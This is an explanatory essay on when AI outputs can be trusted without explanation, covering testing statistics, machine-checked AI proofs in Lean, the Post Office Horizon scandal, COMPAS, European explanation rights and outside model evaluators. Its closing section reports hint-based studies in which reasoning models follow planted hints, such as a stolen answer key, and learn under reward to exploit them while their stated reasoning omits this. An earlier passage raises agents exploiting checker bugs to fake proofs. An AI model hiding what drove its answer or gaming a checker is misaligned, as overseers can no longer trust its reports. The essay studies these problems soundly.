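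Shen avoided asking whether people can trust an AI in general. Instead, a person defines a trust contract, which has three parts: the kind of data the AI will receive, the tasks it must do with them, and a rule for deciding whether it has succeeded. A task can concern fairness or privacy as well as accuracy, provided that a computer can measure it from the AI's behaviour. The person then collects behaviour certificates. Each of these consists of a piece of evidence and a conclusion about how the model behaves, such as "it made 12 errors on 1,000 new cases, so it will make errors on about 1.2 per cent of similar cases". The AI's trustworthiness is the person's estimate of

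P(the AI fulfils the contract | the certificates),

the probability of success given that evidence.

Shen also defined four levels of access to a model, which the Finnish credit score can illustrate:

| Level | What the person can do | Finnish example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, being unaware of the model | The applicant before he asked why he had been refused |
| 1 | Know that the model exists, with little or no ability to run it | The applicant after the lender mentioned an outside score |
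| 2 | Run the model on any input, without seeing inside | Someone free to score as many invented applicants as they like |
| 3 | Run the model and also understand how it works | Someone with the full list of factors and points |

Under these definitions, fulfilling a contract means behaving in a certain way on certain data. Someone with level 2 access can run the model on any data and measure how it behaves, which is sufficient for evaluating trust. Level 3 adds only a view of the model's internals, so evaluating trust does not require interpretability.

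The other half of the claim is weaker in the text than in the subtitle. Shen accepted that a person can sometimes evaluate a simple model by reading it, and described running the model as necessary only on "many real problems". As a program grows, engineers stop relying on reading alone and test it too. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct and had not tried it. The Finnish score was simple enough to evaluate by reading, since anyone who saw the list could tell that men got fewer points than women.

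The proof of sufficiency is valid, but it assumes that anyone allowed to run a model on any data can also get that data. A hospital may have no records from the patients it will treat next year, and then it has to infer from other evidence how the model will perform. Shen acknowledged that this can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can help because it requires less data and is especially good at finding failures. For example, one image classifier had learned to recognise chocolate sauce from the presence of a spoon. A person who discovers this knows that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon, even if there are no such pictures to test it on.

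Shen also mostly set aside cases in which one person uses an AI on another. A loan applicant, for example, has to trust the lender as well as the score, and usually has only level 0 or level 1 access. So even if running a model at will is enough to evaluate it, the people with the most at stake often cannot run it that way.

### When an explanation takes too long

In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argued that people will sometimes have to manage without an explanation even if everyone is honest and wants one. They modelled a person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new idea, the explainer must find a concept the listener already has and connect the idea to it. For example, an engineer could explain a random forest to a doctor by comparing its many decision trees to second opinions, which doctors already understand, but the engineer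 may not think of this comparison before the consultation ends.

The model makes explanation as easy as possible. Both parties want it to succeed, they communicate perfectly, every concept in the explainer's network is linked to every other, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. The only difficulty is that neither knows which concepts they share, so the explainer tries them one at a time. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the average number of attempts is

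N / (K + 1).

With 300 concepts, of which two are shared, an explanation takes 100 attempts on average. If they share 29, it takes ten.

Each failed attempt at an explanation is also evidence that the doctor and the engineer have little in common. Suppose the doctor starts out thinking that every amount of overlap between them is equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1/2 chance of success, and the chance for the next attempt falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. If an explanation would be worth ten minutes of her time, the expected gain from the next attempt falls from 5 minutes to 3.3 and then to 2.5. If each attempt takes three minutes, she should stop after two failures, even if the third attempt would have worked.

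This shows that stopping can be rational, but not that explanation is impossible. If there is any overlap, an explainer in this model will find it eventually. The Finnish Ombudsman's office spent more than a year on one credit score, which no applicant could do while waiting to buy building materials. The explainer in the model also can't ask what the listener knows, which a good teacher does first and a chatbot can do too.

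The failure of an explanation does not make trust reasonable either, because the doctor can reject the advice instead. Truong and colleagues recommended that AI developers build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields. They called trust an "inferior substitute" for explanation, because a person who merely accepts a result cannot adapt it to a new situation or teach it properly to someone else.

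### How much testing is enough?

The case for relying on test results instead of explanations depends on how much the tests can establish. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 randomly chosen patients and it never fails. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.003. At any higher rate, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty, so the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in no more than about 0.3 per cent of cases. This is a good result, but a system with that failure rate would still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

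Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients were pregnant. The hospital has only 20 successes for this group, and solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 14 per cent, so the system could be failing about one pregnant patient in seven despite its flawless test. The hospital would need to test about 1,000 pregnant patients without a failure to bring that limit down to 0.3 per cent. If it kept choosing patients at random, it would have to test about 50,000 people to find that many.

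Neither limit holds if conditions change. The calculation assumes that future patients resemble the ones in the test, and a larger test in the same hospital does not support that assumption. Shen described a common mistake with early medical models, in which developers tested a model on data from one hospital and concluded that it would work in another. Test results can also become outdated when the software is updated, or when people learn what the system looks for and change their behaviour.

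Defenders of testing can reply that the same arithmetic applies to people. A surgeon who has done 20 operations of one kind without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 14 per cent. That is true, although a surgeon's training and general knowledge give some reason to expect sensible behaviour in cases the record does not cover. Defenders can also recommend recruiting more patients from small groups, repeating the tests after each update and monitoring the system in use.

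These are good recommendations, but someone has to know which groups to test. Age and sex are obvious choices, but the pneumonia researchers didn't think of asthma until they saw the strange rule. Explanations can therefore help even someone who trusts only tests decide what to test next.

### Reliable at what, and for whom?

A system can also reliably predict the wrong thing. The pneumonia model, for example, predicted survival under existing care rather than survival at home. More tests of that prediction would only have made people more confident in it.

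Shen would reply that the contract was wrong, and that people should decide exactly what they want before they build a system, then test for that. This is sound advice, but it assumes that people can state their aims completely in advance, which Wiener and Minsky both doubted. Shen accepted that someone who understands a model may notice that it is unfair before they can define the kind of unfairness, but thought it better to work harder on the definitions than to give up on them.

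Another objection is that showing a system is reliable does not explain its decision to the person affected. Tests may satisfy a lender, who cares about results across thousands of loans, but they do not answer an applicant's questions about a refusal. If the lender tells him that its score is right 95 per cent of the time, he learns that the refusal was probably justified, but not whether he is in the other 5 per cent, which facts to correct or whether the lender counted his gender against him.

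One reply is that patients accept a similar answer about drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium can describe the benefits and side effects found in trials, and the patient can decide whether to take it, although nobody can say exactly how it will work in her brain. But an applicant who is refused has no such choice. Another reply is that an institution can give reasons for using a system without explaining each output. For instance, it could publish the system's error rates for men and women and its reasons for choosing that system over others. This would help a regulator or journalist more than the applicant, who may have a separate legal claim to reasons.

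The case for relying on performance is strongest when people can check every answer, agree on what counts as a right one, and don't owe anybody an explanation. Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. A person can check the output of Minsky's square-root program without knowing how it works, and a computer can now do the same for very long proofs.

### How a machine checks a proof

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof, every step has been checked down to the basic rules of logic. This normally requires a computer because there are so many steps. Hales wanted such a check for the proof he and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998, which showed that spheres cannot be stacked more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que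 una solución matemática es*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then led a project to check it by machine, which finished in 2014.

Most recent machine-checked AI proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. One large part of Lean translates what the author writes into very simple steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, an author can write the number as 2k. Its square is then 4k², which is 2 × 2k² and therefore even. The kernel must confirm each of these steps, whether a person or an AI thought of them.

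Such a check covers every even number at once, so the result cannot fail for some small subgroup, as it could after a test on 1,000 cases. It also examines the answer that people want to rely on, whereas a test of a credit score examines other answers, and people must assume that the next one will be similar.

The most famous example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on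 the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's project:

- **The formal statement is right.** The Lean version of the hypothesis has to mean what mathematicians mean by it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the agreed version and found them identical.
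- **The proof is valid.** Several separately written checkers accepted it, so it does not depend on a fault in one of them.

Computers can do almost all the work for the last three, but people have to judge the first. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If somebody wrote the theorem in Lean and forgot the word "positive", an AI could produce a valid disproof, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept it because it correctly disproves the statement as written, even though that statement isn't the theorem. This is the problem of the wrong target again, but it is much more manageable here because the whole purpose fits into a short statement that experts can read.

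The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was written by people who were not involved in the proof. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the answer.

### Who checks the checker?

Lean has had bugs, including some that let people "prove" that 0 = 1. Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that programmers found a burst of new ones in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. People still have to trust the standard axioms of set theory,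 which that proof assumes, but mathematicians have used them for about a century.

Con-leche and nanoda, two checkers written separately in different programming languages, accepted the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists these results and confirms that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks, so this connection is less worrying than it would be if his were the only ones.

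The record of machine-checked AI proofs is also good, though short. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code. By 12 November, according to Xena, mathematicians had retracted three, all without Lean code and all because of a sign error. Even if Lean made no difference, the chance of all three coming from the other 55 per cent would be about one in six (0.55³), and higher if they shared the same mistake. The better reason for confidence is that people know how Lean's kernel works and have built other checkers to compare with it.

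Machine-checked mathematics therefore supports only part of the case for black boxes. It shows that people can sensibly rely on an answer without understanding the AI that found it or the argument for it, because a second program they do understand has checked every step. No such program exists to check a diagnosis or a loan refusal.

### What understanding adds

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a useful comparison because people have both checked the proof by machine and understood it. The conjecture concerns formulas that take many yes-or-no inputs and give a number between 0 and 1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009 that if such a formula is fairly simple and its result varies noticeably, at least one input must substantially influence the result.

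This matters because when a quantum computer looks up only a few inputs, its chance of answering "yes" is given by a formula of this kind. An ordinary computer can repeatedly find and look up the most influential input until the remaining inputs hardly matter. For most possible inputs, it then knows roughly what the quantum computer would answer, without needing vastly more lookups. If the conjecture is true, quantum computers therefore have no enormous advantage in lookups on yes-or-no questions about random data.

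In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found by an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean accepted the main theorems. According to the company's notes, as reported in Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), a human reader has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, and one theorem depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had put into Lean. People who understand the subject can deal with both limits. Four of them, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, worked through the proof and wrote an account of it for other researchers.

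Aaronson himself had not yet understood the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone over it, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Relying on those experts is the kind of dependence that Hardwig defended. Relying on the certificate is different, because a certificate can be good evidence even if no person has understood the argument.

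Once a theorem is certain, understanding its proof can seem optional. Mathematicians had already derived many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". These became theorems on the day of the proof, even though nobody had understood it, because they depended only on the hypothesis being true.

But mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere. The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how hard certain calculations are, show why. They concern the permanent, a number computed by adding up products of entries in a square table with n rows and n columns. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November that the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's lower limit grows roughly like e to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's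 like e to the power (log n)^(5/4). The proofs settle the conjecture, but the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, vastly more than either limit. Someone who understands why Anthropic's argument gives a higher limit than OpenAI's is better placed to narrow that gap.

Understanding a proof can take time. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She asked an AI model called Astra to state one part properly, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper (Aaronson, *Shtetl-Optimized*, 2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, too, said he was presenting the Riemann proof before he had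 mastered the mathematics around it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected that mathematicians would probably need years to reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, and would not be satisfied until they had.

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as a 900-page draft that others were still working through. Its readers can follow the argument, which was written for people, but do not yet know whether it is correct. The machine-checked proof is already known to be correct, even though its readers cannot yet follow it.

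## Who can demand an explanation, 1999 to 2026

Anyone with enough computing power can recheck a Lean proof. But when a computer system called Horizon showed money missing from Britain's local post offices, the people who ran them could not check the figure, because only the Post Office and its software supplier had the necessary records.

### What Horizon did

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed managers who ran most branches, entered each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much the branch should hold. If a manager counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt.

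An error in the record could therefore look like theft. In 2015 a manager in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

Managers could phone a helpline, but the system gave them no way to dispute a figure on screen. They had to accept it to close their accounts and go on trading. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he lost in 2007 after defending himself without a lawyer. An order to pay £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

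### How the burden shifted

Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 because it seemed burdensome, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts went back to an older presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

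The accused can rebut the presumption. According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. But subpostmasters needed error logs to show a possible fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the logs. Subpostmasters who could not say what was wrong with Horizon had trouble explaining which records to ask for, and they could not identify the fault without those records.

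The prosecution still had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. But the Court of Appeal said in 2021 that the Post Office had in practice tried to reverse the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that there had been none. Some managers pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

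The presumption also rests on a confusion between how often a system works and how likely it is to be right about a particular shortfall. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If managers steal from their branches 14 times a year, about half of all shortfalls are false, although the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

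### The convictions and the judgment

Counts of the victims differ. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 failed, and about 236 people sent to prison. Many news reports give a lower figure of more than 700 convictions, which is close to the number of cases the Post Office brought itself. Other prosecutors brought the rest.

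The rise in convictions was visible without examining the software. Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before Horizon, or about eight a year, and more than 50 a year afterwards. The increase was a good reason to find out whether Horizon was faulty. It did not prove a fault, since a better accounting system might have caught thefts that paper records had hidden.

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust, that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts from a distance without the manager's knowledge. Much of the best evidence came from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted handing over. With this record of past failures, the managers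 could make their case without an account of how every part of Horizon worked.

The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, but only for people who appealed. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024, quashed whole classes of convictions at once, defined by the date, the type of offence and the person's work in a branch. Parliament accepted that this might clear some guilty people, because checking each case would have left innocent people waiting for years. Scotland passed its own version of the Act.

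A public inquiry under a retired judge, Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that Williams found senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that the other five volumes were "still some months away", partly because he must let the people he criticises respond first.

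The police are waiting for those volumes too. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that at the end of November 2026 they were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Weizenbaum feared that systems like this would leave no one responsible. The Horizon investigators can still name people who may be responsible, but it has taken more than two decades. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that over 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026.

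### Attempts to change the presumption

The convictions have been overturned, but the presumption was still in force more than a year after the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a new clause in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that her clause would still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, the court would have had to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This is a fair answer to the main practical objection, that nearly all modern evidence passes through a computer and trials would stall if someone had to vouch for every timestamp. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence and that trials there still go ahead.

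Chakrabarti withdrew the clause after ministers offered to work on court rules and guidance instead, and the bill has since become law. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone accused because of a glitch could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New rules about reliability will not help much unless they also deal with access.

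Access to evidence may get harder. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that could help it, and the British government plans to let them use AI to search for it. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that the supplier may keep the design choices behind such tools secret, even from the prosecutors. A defendant accused on the basis of one opaque system, as the subpostmasters were, might have to rely on a second to find evidence that the first was wrong.

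American federal courts have considered a narrower reform. A proposed Rule 707, quoted by CABA, a Mississippi bar association, would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the tests for expert testimony, including reliable methods reliably applied to the facts. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for the time being, and the committee planned to study a revised version.

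### A secret score with warnings

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring system, in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police connected the car to a shooting. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that classed him as a high risk for further crime. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that sold COMPAS treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

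The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers about himself on which the scores depended, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed the same one anyway. It also limited the use of such scores. They cannot decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and every report containing them must warn the judge that:

- the company has not disclosed how it calculates them,
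- they describe groups of offenders and not the particular individual,
- some studies suggest that they rate minority offenders as too risky,
- nobody had yet validated them on Wisconsin's population, and
- they need regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Loomis was better off than the subpostmasters in that he could read the inputs to his score, while Castleton could not find out which entries in his accounts were false. The court also admitted the scoring system's limits, whereas the Post Office had denied those of its own system for years. But Loomis could not tell from the inputs whether the formula weighted them sensibly, and the court upheld the use of the scores without knowing the weights either.

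A judge who reads the warnings also learns that a score may be biased, but not in which direction it is wrong for this defendant, or by how much. Given the experiments on automation bias, some judges will probably keep giving the score too much weight, while others ignore it even when it is informative. One warning was that nobody had collected results for similar defendants in Wisconsin, and those results would have been more useful to judges than the warning.

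### The European right, step by step

European law starts from the person affected. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since May 2018, and a refused applicant can use it as follows:

1. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A refusal of credit can qualify.
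2. There are exceptions. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented.
3. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person bring in a human, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.
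4. Article 15 lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

The right to contest is the regulation's closest provision to contestability, which is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A right to complain is not enough if nobody who receives the complaint can change the result, as with Castleton's 91 calls.

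Lawyers disagreed for years over whether the fourth step was a right to an explanation. The regulation uses the word "explanation" for individual decisions only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people were entitled only to a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before making any decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and so must be good enough to help them use their other rights, including the right to contest. In Beaudouin and colleagues' terms, the dispute was over whether a global explanation is enough or the person can also demand a local one.

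The Court of Justice of the European Union first settled who has to explain a decision based on a credit score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have told her much, since it had only the score.

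In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that a company could otherwise escape the rules by dividing the work with another. Svea Ekonomi had used an outside scoring service in this way. The ruling does not cover every score, because a lender that gives real weight to other information may not draw strongly on the score.

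### What the person must be told

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet then resisted fully explaining how the assessment worked.

The court held that Article 15 grants a right to an explanation. The company must describe, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far the outcome would have changed if their data had been different.

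For the Finnish applicant, such an answer would have to cover all four factors in his score and how they led to the refusal. But a lender could follow the court's suggestion and still mislead him by giving true reasons and leaving one out, as the invented bank in Martens and colleagues' example did with gender. He could notice the omission only if he already knew every factor that counted.

The words "actually applied" also in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A lender that scores people with a short table of points can meet this requirement by reading the table. One that uses a large neural network may have only a post-hoc explanation, and two runs of SHAP can list different reasons for the same refusal. Without banning black boxes, the court made them riskier for a lender that might have to defend its explanation before a judge.

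A company can no longer withhold information just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that refuse access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. This is better than the arrangement in Wisconsin, because at least one independent person can look at the formula before deciding whether it should stay secret.

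Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores on which someone else draws strongly | Those that use the output of a listed high-risk system and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
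| Who must answer | The organisation that makes the decision or score | The organisation that uses the system |
| What the person can get | The logic actually applied, human intervention and a chance to contest | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

If a loan officer approves whatever the score recommends, the decision could look human and weaken an applicant's claim under the GDPR, but Article 86 of the AI Act would still apply. The right under Article 86 was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only those systems, so applicants probably cannot count on it until then.

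### Examination on the public's behalf

A refused applicant can ask about one decision, but hardly anyone can examine a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT-6, which many organisations build into their own products. Public authorities and specialist evaluators have begun to examine these models.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, as The Next Web reported that month. It does not depend on the provider's goodwill to do so, and it can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

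The companies have also voluntarily given some outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access much like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

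The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look better than it is. A public authority appoints bank examiners, so a bank cannot choose them or send them away.

Reuters reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are due to hire auditors before those standards are set.

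In 2012, under pressure from Arbuthnot and other members of Parliament, the Post Office hired an outside firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to review Horizon. The firm's interim report in 2013 found no evidence so far of a system-wide fault, but it described bugs that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office quoted the first finding for years. Second Sight later complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and in 2015 the Post Office ended the firm's contract. Unlike Second Sight, the High Court judge who exposed the bugs in 2019 could order the Post Office to disclose documents, and the Post Office could not dismiss him.

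### Can inspectors stand in for the person affected?

There is a good case for relying on inspectors. Most people will never ask for an explanation, and many who receive one will not be able to judge it. Inspectors can compare thousands of cases and find patterns that no single applicant could see. In Finland, it took the Ombudsman's office to discover how the score worked. It is also safer for a company to show a secret formula to six people under an agreement than to every customer.

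But only the affected person knows some of the facts. Subpostmasters knew they had not taken the money. A credit applicant knows that the unpaid bill on their file belongs to somebody with a similar name. An inspector checking the whole system might find it 99.99 per cent accurate and stop there, but a person in the remaining 0.01 per cent needs to know which fact to correct.

Inspectors also examine only what their task covers. METR may establish that a model does not deceive its developers, which is valuable, but a lender can still instruct that model to mark applicants down for where they live. Someone would have to examine the lender's instructions and records to discover this, and an evaluator working at Anthropic or OpenAI would not normally see them.

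Inspection and individual explanation therefore cannot fully replace each other, and inspectors can use individual complaints to decide where to look. Many subpostmasters who phoned the helpline were told that nobody else was having problems with Horizon. Once they found one another, their separate accounts gave them reason to demand the error log, which they could then use to prove their claims in court.

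## Language models that give their own reasons, 2023 to 2026

Users can ask a language model such as Claude or GPT-6 to explain its own decisions, which subpostmasters could not do with Horizon. If a lender uses such a model to assess applications, anyone with access to it can type "Why did you refuse this applicant?" and get a fluent answer within seconds. MYCIN answered WHY by displaying the rule it was applying, and LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from many runs of a model. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes a recipe, by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the refusal.

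Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, comes before the answer and can influence it, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. Companies now train "reasoning models" to write out their working first, sometimes at length. The model generates each new word from all the text so far, including its own working. Suppose it has to multiply 47 by 36 and subtract 200. If it writes down 1,692 for the multiplication, it can use that number to reach 1,492. If someone changed the 1,692 to 1,792 and the model then answered 1,592, it must have used the written number.

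The reasoning a model writes does not always help it reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

### Testing stated reasons with a hint

Researchers usually test whether stated reasons are faithful as follows:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
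2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether language models' reasoning mentions hints placed in their prompts. Some hints were opinions from a supposed expert, while others were patterns, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

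In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful texts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is a poor sign of faithfulness. Chen's team also trained models in settings where following a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

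Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the answer changed to the one in the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

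These rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, against 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser judge and possible updates to the model. A second method shows how much the judge matters. It searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

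| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

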